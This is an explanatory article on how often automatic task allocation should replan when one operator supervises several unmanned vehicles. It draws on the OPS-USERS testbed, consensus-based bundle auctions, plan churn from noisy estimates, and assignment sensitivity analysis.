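# How often automatic task allocation should replan when one person supervises several unmanned vehicles

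## How a new plan reaches the operator

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles that carry no crew. A single unmanned vehicle has typically needed several operators, often more people than a comparable crewed vehicle needs, and researchers have long wanted one person to supervise a whole group instead. Nobody can steer four or five vehicles by hand at once, so in these designs software steers them. Software also handles task allocation, which means deciding which vehicle does which task, and in what order.

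The first allocation of a mission soon goes out of date because targets appear, move and disappear, fuel runs down, and headquarters changes its priorities. The software therefore has to replan, which means computing a new allocation during the mission. It can do this every few seconds, but the operator needs longer than that just to read the new plan, and has other work to do.

Most designs send the supervisor some new plans but not all of them, depending on which decisions the designers reserve for the human. A supervisor who received every new plan would spend the mission reading plans. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and, in the end, poorer performance by the whole system. But if the supervisor never sees a plan,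 nobody checks the software's criteria for a good plan against what the mission needs.

### The running case: OPS-USERS

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from one testbed, the Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS). Researchers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences developed it with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes it in detail. One operator is responsible for four vehicles: a fixed-wing and a rotary-wing aircraft for searching, a surface vessel, and an armed aircraft. Together, the vehicles search for an unknown number of moving targets, track the ones they find, and destroy the hostile ones. People have also used the same displays to control small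 real aircraft and ground vehicles, but the replanning experiments used simulated vehicles.

The vehicles have four kinds of task: searching for targets, tracking those they have found, neutralizing hostile ones (which only the armed aircraft can do) and returning to base to refuel. Tracking is intermittent, to leave the vehicles free for other work. When a vehicle finishes a spell of tracking, its software creates a task to track the target again later, timed by how fast uncertainty about the target's position will grow. New tasks therefore keep appearing even when the vehicles find no new targets.

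The operator has other work besides reviewing plans. When a vehicle finds a target, an alert prompts the operator to classify it as hostile, friendly or unknown and to give it a high, medium or low priority. The operator also receives intelligence, orders and questions from a simulated command center through a chat window, and can create a search task anywhere on the map by right-clicking there. This is useful because the software plans search paths only four waypoints ahead, since the computation grows exponentially with path length, and a person looking at the whole map can notice a large unsearched corner beyond that range.

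Each vehicle carries a processor with its own planning module, and the vehicles divide tasks among themselves by exchanging bids in a consensus auction. Before the operator commits the vehicles to a set of tasks, a program on the ground called the central mission manager checks whether they could carry it out, using a centralized copy of the task planner.

The operator therefore reviews a forecast. Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that a proposed plan's predicted score depends on a prediction of how the vehicles will bid. The vehicles do the actual bidding after the operator approves the plan, and the outcome may not match the prediction exactly.

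### What the operator approves, and what changes without approval

The design separates the approved task list, which is the set of tasks the operator has agreed should be done, from the vehicle assignment, which pairs each of those tasks with a vehicle. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, call the task list the strategic-level plan and treat the assignment as part of a tactical-level plan. The software cannot change the task list without the operator, but it can change the assignment whenever the onboard planners call for a change.

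Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, explains that after the operator approves a plan, the vehicles receive only a prioritized task list and divide the tasks among themselves. The interface offers no way to command a single vehicle, so an operator who dislikes what the vehicles are doing has to influence them through the tasks, for example by adding a search task that forces them to divide the work again.

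Suppose the operator has approved tracking a boat, and the rotary-wing aircraft takes the job. If the fixed-wing aircraft is closer a minute later, the two can swap tasks without new approval, since the approved task list hasn't changed and the boat will still be tracked. Cummings and colleagues allow this because the vehicles can adjust the plan faster by communicating directly than by waiting for a person or a central planner, and they can keep working when the link to the ground station fails.

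The same authors limit these swaps to changes that leave the overall quality of the plan unaffected, which can only mean quality as measured by the planner's own score. An operator who was counting on the rotary-wing aircraft to stay near the boat for a reason the score leaves out has no say in the swap.

The operator may also get no notice of a swap. The descriptions of the interface include alerts for a newly found target and for a better plan, but none for a swap. The map shows the vehicles as icons and has a timeline of mission events, so an attentive operator could notice that an aircraft has turned around and work out why, but this is much weaker notice than an alert.

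The software also makes several decisions without the operator's approval. It chooses the vehicles' paths, schedules return visits to known targets, and handles all refueling. A vehicle may return early to refuel if that lets it finish more tasks on time. The operator chooses before the mission whether each vehicle should loiter or search in its spare time, and the software handles the rest.

Even after approving a plan that contains a neutralize task, the operator must confirm that the target is hostile and approve each weapon release separately. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) makes the mutual dependence of operator and automation part of its definition of the system, in which the operator can neither take full manual control nor leave the mission to run automatically.

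### Four rates

The "replanning rate" of such a system can mean at least four different things, and the literature does not always use "replanning" in the same way. Clare and colleagues use it to mean that the operator opens the review screen and compares a suggested plan with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts it. An engineer who works on the onboard planners would mean something that happens far more often.

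The table lists the rates used in the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, which had ten-minute sessions. The last column gives counts calculated from those rates.

| Rate | Value in OPS-USERS | Times in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles' planning loop | once a second | 600 |
| Production of an improved plan | about every 10 seconds | about 60 |
| Prompt to the operator | every 30, 45 or 120 seconds | about 20, 13 or 5 |
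| Operator opens the review screen | at any time | the operator's choice |

In each pass through the planning loop, the vehicles share their positions, their intended paths and their latest estimates of where the targets are. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the planner can compute a complete allocation in less than a second. The assignment could therefore change every second, though it does not necessarily do so.

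An improved plan, one with a better predicted score than the current plan, typically became available about every ten seconds. Cummings and colleagues wanted to compare fixed prompt intervals (the time between alerts that invite the operator to review a new plan), so their software held improved plans back until the next prompt was due. The intervals had a standard deviation of about five seconds. At the 30-second setting, roughly one improved plan in three could reach the operator through a prompt, and at the 120-second setting, roughly one in twelve. Cummings and colleagues used even spacing for experimental control, and they note that a planner in actual use would probably not produce plans so regularly.

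The prompt interval affects the vehicles as well as the operator. Although the vehicles plan once a second regardless of the interval, they cannot bid on a new task until the operator approves it. If the operator opens the review screen only when prompted, a track task created just after a review may wait for almost the whole interval. For tasks that arrive at random moments, the average wait would be half the interval, or about 15 seconds at the shortest setting and a minute at the longest. Meanwhile, vehicles with nothing else to do can go on searching. A longer prompt interval therefore shifts the vehicles' effort from tracking and neutralizing toward searching, apart from any effect on the operator's attention, and the experimental results on area searched have to be interpreted with this in mind.

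The fourth rate is how often the operator looks at a new plan. Operators can open the review screen by pressing a button, whether or not there has been a prompt. They can also ignore prompts, and many did. Only nine of the 31 people in the experiment followed the instruction to review plans at the prompted times. When an operator ignores a prompt, the vehicles continue with the last approved task list and keep adjusting the assignments within it. In a later experiment, Clare and colleagues gave operators a dial to set the prompt interval from 1 to 360 seconds, and the option of turning the prompts off. The dial controlled only the alerts, so the experimenters measured separately how often operators looked at a new plan.

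### One plan, from proposal to approval

In a hypothetical example, a search aircraft finds a vehicle on a road. The operator classifies it as hostile and gives it high priority. There are now two new tasks, track and neutralize, and neither is on the approved task list.

The planner on the ground computes an allocation that includes the new tasks and scores it. In the original version of the testbed, as Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe it, the score rewarded the number of assigned tasks, weighted by priority, and favored plans with less travel time between tasks. A small graph in the corner of the map plots the predicted scores of the proposed and current plans as two lines. The proposed plan's line rises above the other when the planner has found a plan with a higher predicted score.

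A new plan can trigger an alert only if its predicted score exceeds the current plan's by at least 10 percent. This threshold is the acceptance margin, the amount by which a new plan must beat the current one before it replaces it or goes to the operator. If the current plan scores 100, a plan scoring 112 qualifies but one scoring 108 does not. Later versions of the testbed used a 5 percent margin, so results from the different experiments are not all based on the same trigger. The experiment that Clare reanalyzed in 2013 used the 5 percent margin and had no set prompt interval, so an alert came whenever a plan cleared the margin. In the fixed-interval experiments, a plan that cleared the margin was also held until the next scheduled prompt.

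When the alert comes, a button marked "replan" turns green and flashes, and a sound plays. The operator can finish other work before pressing the button, which opens a review screen called the schedule comparison tool. The experiment with fixed intervals used a single display, on the assumption that users would be in the field with only a laptop. The display could not show the review screen and the map at the same time, so the operator could not see the vehicles while reviewing a plan.

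Three shapes run across the top of the screen. The gray one on the left represents the current schedule, and the green one on the right represents the schedule the software proposes. The blue one between them represents the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and changes as the operator experiments. The upper part of each shape is a grid that shows how much of the area the vehicles would search. The lower part is a ladder with a rung for each priority level, and each rung is filled according to the percentage of tasks at that level that the plan assigns. A fuller shape means a better plan. The designers wanted the operator to be able to compare plans at a glance, without remembering numbers.

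In the example, the proposal might include the hostile target but leave out a search task that the operator cares about. The operator can make a "what if" query by dragging that task from the list of unassigned tasks into a large triangle in the center of the screen. The planner tries to build a schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the result, including any loss elsewhere. If no such schedule exists, because there is too little time or fuel or because higher-priority tasks need the vehicles, the task pops back out of the triangle. The operator can repeat this with other tasks, and none of these queries affects the vehicles yet.

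Finally, the operator accepts the proposal, accepts the modified working schedule, or cancels and keeps the current plan. The nine participants who worked with the prompts changed about 30 percent of the proposed schedules. Once the operator accepts a schedule, the new task list goes out, the vehicles bid, and one or more of them begin to follow the target on the road. The armed aircraft shadows the target until permission to fire arrives in the chat window and the operator approves the release.

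The shapes on the screen show how much a plan would achieve, but not how much it would change the vehicles' current assignments. Two plans that search the same area and assign the same percentage of tasks at each priority level produce identical shapes, even if every vehicle has a different job in the second. This follows from the goal-based design, which deliberately frees the operator from deciding which vehicle does what. As a result, an operator may accept what looks like a modest improvement and return to the map to find all four vehicles heading somewhere new.

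### How researchers measure the effect on the operator

Researchers studying this process record mission results, such as the number of targets found, but they also need to measure its effect on the operator. The most common measure is utilization, the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. In OPS-USERS, these tasks are creating search tasks, classifying targets, approving weapon releases, answering chat messages and working in the review screen. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance dropped significantly once utilization passed about 70 percent.

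Software can log utilization without interrupting anyone. But time in the review screen counts as busy time, so more frequent reviews raise utilization unless each review gets shorter or the operator drops other work. Monitoring does not count as busy time, so an operator who spends a minute studying the map to understand why two aircraft have just changed places is recorded as idle. Utilization is therefore a poor measure of any mental effort that unannounced swaps require.

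Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, a definition Clare takes from a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The three parts build on one another. For example, an operator may notice that the surface vessel has turned south, understand that it has taken over a track task from one of the aircraft, and foresee that the northern inlet will be unwatched for the next few minutes. Clare puts most weight on noticing the change, because an operator who has not noticed a problem cannot decide in time to step in.

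Clare, following a 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust in automation as the operator's attitude that the software will help achieve the operator's goals in an uncertain situation where the operator is vulnerable. Operators who trust a planner too much may accept its schedules without looking for contrary evidence, and those who trust it too little may spend too much time adjusting them. Ideally, an operator's trust matches how reliable the planner is in the situation at hand.

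Earlier studies often let the operator choose between automatic and manual control, so a switch to manual was a visible sign of distrust. OPS-USERS has no manual mode. A distrustful operator can open the review screen more often, run more "what if" queries or add more search tasks, but a diligent operator with well-judged trust might do the same, so this behavior alone does not show distrust.

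## How a consensus auction reassigns tasks

An aircraft in OPS-USERS can turn around a minute after the operator approves a plan. Whether it does depends on the rules of the vehicles' auction, especially how vehicles treat their existing assignments when they bid again.

In a simple auction, an auctioneer announces a task, each vehicle replies with a bid, and the highest bidder gets the task. The bid is how much the mission score would rise if that vehicle did the task, so a vehicle near the target usually bids more than one far away. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each vehicle calculates its bids from its own picture of the situation. This method depends on the auctioneer, so if it fails or drops out of radio range, the tasks go unassigned.

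*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two auction methods that work without an auctioneer. Each vehicle records the highest bid it has made or received for each task, and which vehicle made that bid. Vehicles pass these records to their neighbors (the vehicles they can communicate with directly) until the records match. The simpler method, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), assigns each vehicle one task at a time. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which OPS-USERS uses, can assign a vehicle several tasks to do in sequence.

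### Bundles, bids and releases

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle independently builds a bundle, the ordered set of tasks it has bid for. It starts with the task that would add most to its score, then picks the task that would add most given the first, and continues until the bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks. The method is greedy because the vehicle never checks whether a different first choice would have led to a better set.

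Each bid is the task's marginal score:

bid = (score of the best route that includes the new task) − (score of the current route)

To find the best route, the vehicle tries the new task at every position in its existing route. It may do a task first even though it added it last, so it has to store the order in which it added tasks separately from the order in which it will do them. It adds a task only if its bid beats the highest recorded bid for that task.

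In the second phase, neighboring vehicles compare records. If a neighbor reports a higher bid for a task, the vehicle copies that entry, even if the bid came from a third vehicle. Information about a bid therefore spreads through vehicles that are not bidding on the task. If vehicle A's record shows B as the winner and B's record shows A, the vehicles clear the entry and reopen the task.

A vehicle that loses a task removes it from its bundle, along with every task it added afterwards, because its bids on those later tasks assumed it would also be doing the lost one. The vehicle then rebuilds its bundle from that point, and the two phases repeat until nothing changes.

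Suppose three vehicles, A, B and C, can each hold at most two tasks. Task T1 is worth 50 to A and 48 to B. Task T4 is worth 24 to C and 30 to B, but only 20 to B if B also does T1, because B would then reach T4 later. All other bids are too low to win.

| Step | A's bundle | B's bundle | C's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of bidding | T1 at 50 | T1 at 48, then T4 at 20 | T4 at 24 |
| After the first exchange | T1 at 50 | empty | T4 at 24 |
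| Second round of bidding | T1 at 50 | T4 at 30 | T4 at 24 |
| After the second exchange | T1 at 50 | T4 at 30 | empty |

B loses T1 to A in the first exchange. It then has to give up T4 too, whether or not C has bid, because its bid of 20 for T4 assumed a detour it will no longer make. Without T1, B can bid 30 for T4, which beats C's bid. The auction ends with A doing T1 and B doing T4, for a total of 80, the best these three vehicles can achieve.

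### What the guarantees require

Choi and colleagues prove that CBBA ends in a conflict-free assignment, in which no two vehicles hold the same task, if the scoring scheme meets certain conditions. The main condition is diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task must never become worth more to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on other tasks. B's values for T4 satisfy this condition, since they fall from 30 to 20 when B adds T1.

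The bidding stops because adding tasks to a bundle never raises a bid. No rival can ever beat the highest bid that any vehicle could make for any task at the outset, which in the example is A's 50. Once every vehicle has heard about that bid, the pairing of that vehicle and task is permanent. The same reasoning then applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks (B's 30), and so on until the tasks run out.

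The locations of tasks can easily break the condition. Suppose two boats are close together and far from everything else. Aircraft D would gain 10 by visiting the north boat and another 30 by then visiting the south one. Aircraft E would gain 11 by visiting the south boat first and another 30 by then visiting the north one. E outbids D for the north boat, 30 to 10, and D outbids E for the south boat, 30 to 11. Each has lost the first task in its bundle, so each releases both tasks, and the bidding can repeat indefinitely.

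The usual remedy is to cap the bids. Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations*, do this for satellites that divide targets among themselves, because their scoring program doesn't always give diminishing gains. Their method, called bid warping, caps each bid at the vehicle's bid for the previous task in its bundle. D would then bid 10 for each boat and E would bid 11 for each, so E would take both and the auction would end. However, a capped bid no longer reflects the task's real value.

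The guarantee also requires that messages can travel from any vehicle to any other, if necessary through vehicles in between. If a hill blocks radio contact between two halves of the fleet, each half can settle its own auction and send a vehicle to the same boat. When contact returns, one of the two vehicles loses the boat and every task it added to its bundle afterwards, so restoring contact can itself cause a round of reassignment.

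Even a connected network may lose messages. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated six allocation methods, including an asynchronous version of CBBA in which robots bid without waiting for one another. In one part of the study, four stationary robots had to divide ten targets. Asynchronous CBBA reached a complete assignment that then stayed unchanged in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communication, but in only nine when half of all messages were lost. This is probably because the robots sent only entries that had changed, so they might not resend a lost one. A method in which each robot also predicts its neighbors' plans stayed stable in all 100 trials with the same message loss.

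CBBA tolerates more disagreement between vehicles about the situation. Vehicles exchange bids and can compare them without knowing each other's positions or routes, so A and B can have different estimates of where a boat is and still agree that A will go. Choi and colleagues show that the assignment stays free of conflicts in such cases. The assignment may still be poor if A bid high only because its estimate was wrong.

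*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the proven minimum as 50 percent of the best possible total when the aim is to maximize the sum of the vehicles' scores. The result can come close to this minimum. Suppose each aircraft can take one task, D values the north boat at 50 and the south boat at 49, and E can reach only the north boat, which it values at 49. D takes the north boat and E has nothing to do, so the total is 50. If D had gone south, E could have taken the north boat, and the total would have been 98.

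Typical results are better than that, though they depend on the goal. In Lott and Honary's ten-target trials with perfect communication, the asynchronous CBBA gave a median total travel of 61.5 steps. A genetic algorithm that searched over plans for the whole team needed 50, but took about 15 times as much computing. When the mission has to finish quickly, the longest route of any single robot matters, and a sum of individual scores is a poor measure of it. That route was 40 steps with CBBA and 21 with the genetic algorithm.

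The floor applies to each run of the auction separately, so two successive runs can both satisfy it even if the second moves every task to a different vehicle.

### The same event under two restart rules

In the earlier example with three vehicles, A is doing T1 and B is doing T4. B then moves, and its value for T1 rises from 48 to 55. Its value for T4 is still 30 if it does only T4, and 20 if it does T4 after T1.

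Suppose the vehicles now rerun the auction from scratch, clearing every bundle and every recorded bid. B bids 55 on T1, then adds T4 at 20. It wins T1 over A's bid of 50 but loses T4 to C's bid of 24. T4 was the last task in B's bundle, so B keeps T1. The new plan totals 79, one point less than before. Both tasks have moved to a different vehicle, and A has no task. Giving T1 to B instead of A adds 5 points, but moving T4 from B to C loses 6, and B's bid of 55 does not include that loss.

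Suppose instead that B keeps T4 in its bundle when the bidding starts. Doing both tasks would be worth 75 to B (55 for T1 and 20 for T4), and T4 alone is worth 30, so B's marginal bid for T1 is 45. That doesn't beat A's bid of 50, so A keeps T1 and B keeps T4.

B moved by the same amount in both cases, and all the vehicles had the same information. Only the restart rule differed, which determines what the vehicles keep and what they clear before they bid again. How much a plan changes therefore depends on the designers' choice of restart rule as well as on events.

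Keeping the old bundle is not always better. The table shows the total score under each rule for several values of T1 to B.

| B's new value for T1 | Total after a rerun from scratch | Total if B keeps T4 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 75 | 80 |
| 55 | 79 | 80 |
| 58 | 82 | 80 |
| 61 | 85 | 81 |

Between 50 and 56, the fresh auction changes the plan and makes it worse. Above 56, it finds a better plan that the other rule misses. Under that rule, B takes T1 only at 61, when its marginal bid reaches 51, and it also keeps T4. T4 would now add 24 to C's score and adds only 20 to B's, but C can't beat B's old bid of 30, which is still on record. A bundle kept too long can contain outdated bids, which the release rule exists to prevent.

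In OPS-USERS, the swap at 55 would not need approval, even though all three vehicles would change what they were doing. Cummings and colleagues intend such swaps to leave the plan's quality unchanged, but a new auction does not ensure this, because no vehicle compares the new total with the old one.

*Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation* (Velhal and Sundaram, 2020) describes a simulation in which three drones intercepted 15 intruders heading for a protected zone and recomputed the allocation at every time step. In the paper's version of CBBA, a vehicle that loses any task has its entire bundle cancelled, including tasks it added before the lost one. When one new intruder appeared, a drone changed its route to meet it, and some of that drone's other targets passed to a second drone. Later, one intruder was unassigned for a few steps until a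 third drone took it. The frequent changes did not prevent any of the 15 interceptions, but a person watching would have had trouble saying which drone was covering which intruder. Some of the changes were unavoidable under any rule because the interceptions had to happen at exact times.

Other designs protect work in progress. In Lott and Honary (2026), *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, four simulated robots visited 50 targets, 42 of which appeared during the mission. When a new target was announced, each robot kept its current destination, the targets already assigned to it and the rest of its route, and bid on the new target with that plan in place. The study compared announcing each target immediately with releasing targets in batches. Holding targets for a batch resembles the wait for an operator's approval in OPS-USERS. When targets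 were sparse, batches of four delayed the average visit by 20 to 24 seconds, mostly because targets had to wait for the batch to fill.

In 11 of 48 comparisons, robots that heard of targets in batches did more allocation work than robots that heard of each target immediately. Robots keep exchanging bids and repairing their routes between announcements, so a designer can't assume that restarting the auction less often will make the vehicles reconsider their assignments less often.

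### CBBA in 2025 and 2026

CBBA is still the usual starting point for this kind of work. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on assigning weapons to targets, calls CBAA a seminal contribution and presents CBBA as its extension to bundles of tasks. Recent variants add deadlines, limits on what a vehicle can carry, or a neural network that helps build the bundle. According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, most of them keep the basic task-by-task bidding.

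Much recent work aims to reduce the number of messages vehicles send. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), a vehicle broadcasts only when a defined event occurs and otherwise just listens. This cut communication by 52 percent with equivalent allocations. Because the allocations are equivalent, the operator still has the same changes to follow.

Some designers change the rule for when the auction restarts. In *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems*, Perone and Hays (2026) have satellites rerun a modified CBBA every time one of them observes an object. This alone would make constant switching likely, so they bar a satellite from changing targets while it is rotating toward its current one, since switching then would waste fuel and miss the observation. They also exclude objects from the bidding if their positions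 are already well known.

Full agreement takes time, so some systems stop before reaching it. In the original procedure, vehicles continue until several rounds have passed without new messages. Niziolek and colleagues found this too slow for their simulated constellation of 108 satellites, which had to finish bidding in time to schedule the next observations. Their satellites stop after one round without messages or when they reach a fixed limit on rounds. Conflicts fell quickly and reached zero after about 57 rounds. The total score stayed within 1 percent of a centralized planner's throughout, which suggests that stopping early would have lowered it only slightly.

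That result may not carry over to a small fleet. The constellation had about 1.7 satellites for each visible target, so little was wasted when two satellites watched the same target. If two of the four vehicles in OPS-USERS chased the same boat, half the fleet would be doing one job. The loss was also larger than the planner's score indicated. When the auction assigned tasks, the satellites tracked 19 percent of targets to within five kilometers, compared with 35 percent under centralized tasking with the same method of combining their measurements.

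Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, go further and limit each negotiation to a single exchange of messages. In the first auction between A, B and C, stopping after one exchange would leave A with T1, C with T4 and B with nothing, for a total of 74. There is no conflict, but B has released T4 and has not yet been able to bid 30 for it. Under their scheme a robot without a target bids again in its next decision cycle, so B would soon take T4. By then C might already be on its way there, and the supervisor would see it change course on the map. In full CBBA the vehicles would have settled this before any of them moved.

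Their design also limits the effect because a robot that still has a valid target keeps pursuing it instead of reopening the bidding. When B's value for T1 rose to 55, B would have continued with T4. In simulation, the method completed about as many tasks as methods that communicate far more, often with a tenth of the network traffic.

Designers can also save computing time by planning less far ahead. Lott and Honary tried bundle limits from two to twelve tasks for the asynchronous CBBA, and a limit of two gave the least travel. When the robots had to agree on a complete division of 50 targets before moving, the median computing time was 310 seconds. When they bid for only two targets at a time and kept bidding as they moved, computing for the whole mission took about a quarter of a second. With a limit of two, a robot that loses one task also gives up at most one other. But the robots then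 make most of their decisions on the move. Even with ten targets, they called the allocation software an average of 108 times per mission.

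## Why plans change when little has changed

Vehicles can call their allocation software often without changing plans, because it may return the plan they already have. When it returns a different one, the cause is often an event the fleet clearly should respond to. For example, *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* (2023) describes power-line inspection drones whose planner runs again when a drone finishes a task, a new task arrives, the details of a task change, a drone loses or regains radio contact, or a battery fault leaves a drone unable to finish its plan.

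Plan churn means repeated changes of plan that bring little or no gain in mission value. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is churn. Losing one of four vehicles may force the planner to reassign half the tasks, but this is justified because the old plan would leave the lost vehicle's tasks undone. A planner that keeps switching an aircraft between two equally valuable boats is churning, even though only one assignment changes each time. A fair test is to score the old and new plans with the same, best available information and see whether the new one is clearly better.

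### Noisy measurements and nearly equal plans

Sensor data on where targets are and what they are contain errors, which carry over into the planner's scores. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, call CBBA extremely sensitive to this noise. They simulated two aircraft and three targets, and added a random error to each target's score at every update. One aircraft wasted flying time switching among all three targets, then settled on target 2 although target 1 was the best choice. Bertuccelli and colleagues suggest that constant reassignment could also lead operators to make more errors, but they did not test this with operators.

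Noise causes the most switching when two plans are nearly equal. Suppose two plans are equally good, the errors in their estimated values are independent from one update to the next, and the planner always picks the plan that looks better. At each update, the plan not in use has an even chance of looking better, so with one update a second the planner switches 30 times a minute on average.

If one plan is truly better, the planner switches less often. Let *p* be the chance that the worse plan looks better at a given update. A switch occurs when two successive updates favor different plans, which has this probability:

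chance of a switch = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The table gives the resulting number of switches per minute, assuming normally distributed errors. The true gap between the plans is in units of the standard deviation of the error in the estimated gap.

| True gap between the plans | Update every second | Every 10 seconds | Every 30 seconds | Every 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 (one every four minutes) |
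| One standard deviation | 16 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Two standard deviations | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

A fleet often has more than two possible plans. If four are equally good, three of them differ from the current plan, so the chance of a switch at each update rises to three quarters.

Real errors are usually correlated from one update to the next, which would lower these figures. If the software places a boat 300 meters too far north, it will probably make almost the same mistake a second later. In the extreme case where errors stay fixed for a minute and then change completely, the planner would switch between two equal plans once every two minutes on average, even if it ran every second. The figures also apply only if nothing holds the current plan in place. In OPS-USERS, the acceptance margin does this for the operator's alerts but not for the vehicles' bidding.

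Ties can cause switching even when the sensors are accurate. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) lists causes inside a single robot's planner, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the order in which the program stores its options, and changes in the weight it gives to saving energy as the battery runs down. Sensor data that arrive out of step can also make successive planning cycles produce different assessments of the same patch of ground. In one of Howard's examples, the planner's scores for three squares near the start of a route vary by about 1 percent, and a robot that replans at every step keeps rewriting its first three moves for almost no gain.

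When plans tie, a team must also agree on which one to follow. In *Min-Max Uniform Circle Formation by Asynchronous Mobile Robots* (2026), robots must spread out around a circle, and several assignments of robots to points can be equally good. The paper's solution requires the robots to agree on one assignment at the start and keep it, whatever they observe on the way.

Switching often dies down on its own as a vehicle makes progress. If an aircraft is equally far from two boats in opposite directions, flying one kilometer toward one of them leaves it two kilometers closer to that boat than to the other, which breaks the tie. If the boats are far away and close together, the same kilometer brings the aircraft nearer to both, and the tie can last for most of the flight. Switching then wastes little fuel, but the operator can't tell which boat the aircraft will visit.

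### How far the costs can move

It would help to know in advance whether a plan is fragile. Michael, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem*, work out how far the costs can change before the best assignment does. They consider the case where each vehicle takes at most one task and the aim is to minimize the total cost. Suppose these are the travel times in minutes for two aircraft and two boats:

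| | North boat | South boat |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 6 | 9 |
| Aircraft B | 8 | 7 |

Sending A north and B south takes 13 minutes of flying in total, and the opposite assignment takes 17. If only one travel time changes, it has to change by four minutes to make the two totals equal. For example, A's trip north could rise from 6 minutes to 10, or its trip south could fall from 9 to 5.

If all four travel times can change together, much smaller changes are enough to alter the choice of plan. Suppose both trips in the current plan take a minute longer than expected and both trips in the alternative take a minute less. Both plans then total 15 minutes. Each travel time can therefore move by only one minute, a quarter of the gap between the plans, before the choice might change. Changes that shorten the current plan or lengthen the alternative can be any size without affecting the choice.

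The general rule divides each cost's individual tolerance by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of assigned tasks, so the divisor is four for two tasks and six for three. Michael and colleagues give an example with three vehicles and three tasks, where the best assignment costs 15 + 5 + 9 = 29. The cost of 15 could rise by 51 on its own before the assignment changed, and the cost of 5 could rise by 157. Dividing by six gives the amounts by which they can safely change when all the costs change at once, which are 8.5 and about 26. These limits are stricter than necessary here, because the next-best plan swaps the tasks of just two vehicles. Only four costs differ between the two plans, and each would have to move by 12.75 to produce a tie. The third vehicle's assignment is much more secure, so any churn would probably involve the same two vehicles swapping the same two tasks.

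These tolerances can show when reassignment is pointless. If the possible error in every measured cost is smaller than its tolerance, the assignment that looks best is truly the best. In the two-aircraft example, the planner can keep its assignment if every travel time is accurate to within a minute. If the times could be wrong by two minutes, the other assignment might be better, but an update that favors it doesn't prove that it is.

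The test doesn't apply directly to OPS-USERS. It requires a known limit on the errors and works for one task per vehicle, whereas the cost of a task in a CBBA bundle depends on the rest of the route. CBBA's restart rule can also make a new run switch to a worse plan, as in the example with A, B and C.

### Vehicles that change the costs by moving

As vehicles carry out a plan, the distances it was based on change. If plans are judged by a simple score, such as total distance, this shouldn't change which plan is best. If each vehicle flies straight to its target, it gets one kilometer closer for every kilometer flown, and it can't approach any other target faster than that. A plan that starts with the lowest total distance therefore keeps the lowest total. Michael and colleagues conclude that once the vehicles have the best assignment and are flying the shortest paths, reassigning them can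 only increase the total distance.

Other scores lack this property. In *SCRAM*, MacAlpine, Price and Stone call an assignment rule dynamically consistent if it keeps producing the same assignment while the robots carry it out and the targets stay still. They show that minimizing the sum of squared distances, which penalizes long trips heavily, is not dynamically consistent. Going from five kilometers away to four reduces the square by 9, while going from four to three reduces it by only 7. The squared distances for long trips in a rejected plan can therefore fall faster than those for short trips in the chosen plan.

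Suppose aircraft A has 5 kilometers to fly to its target and aircraft B has 15. If they exchanged targets, A would have 6.40 kilometers to fly and B would have 14.57. The table compares the two plans at the start and after each aircraft has flown 3 kilometers toward its original target.

| | Distances in the original plan | Distances after an exchange | Sum of squares, original | Sum of squares, exchanged |
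|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 and 15 km | 6.40 and 14.57 km | 250 | 253.2 |
| After 3 km of flight | 2 and 12 km | 3.58 and 11.60 km | 148 | 147.4 |

The planner now swaps the targets, even though A is only 2 kilometers from its destination. The swap adds more than a kilometer to the total flight distance but shortens the longest trip by 0.4 kilometers. The targets haven't moved, the measurements are perfect, and the aircraft have only followed their instructions.

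MacAlpine, Price and Stone built their rules for teams of simulated soccer-playing robots. One rule minimizes the longest trip, then the next longest, and so on. The proof that this rule is dynamically consistent assumes that all robots move at the same constant speed in straight lines toward fixed positions.

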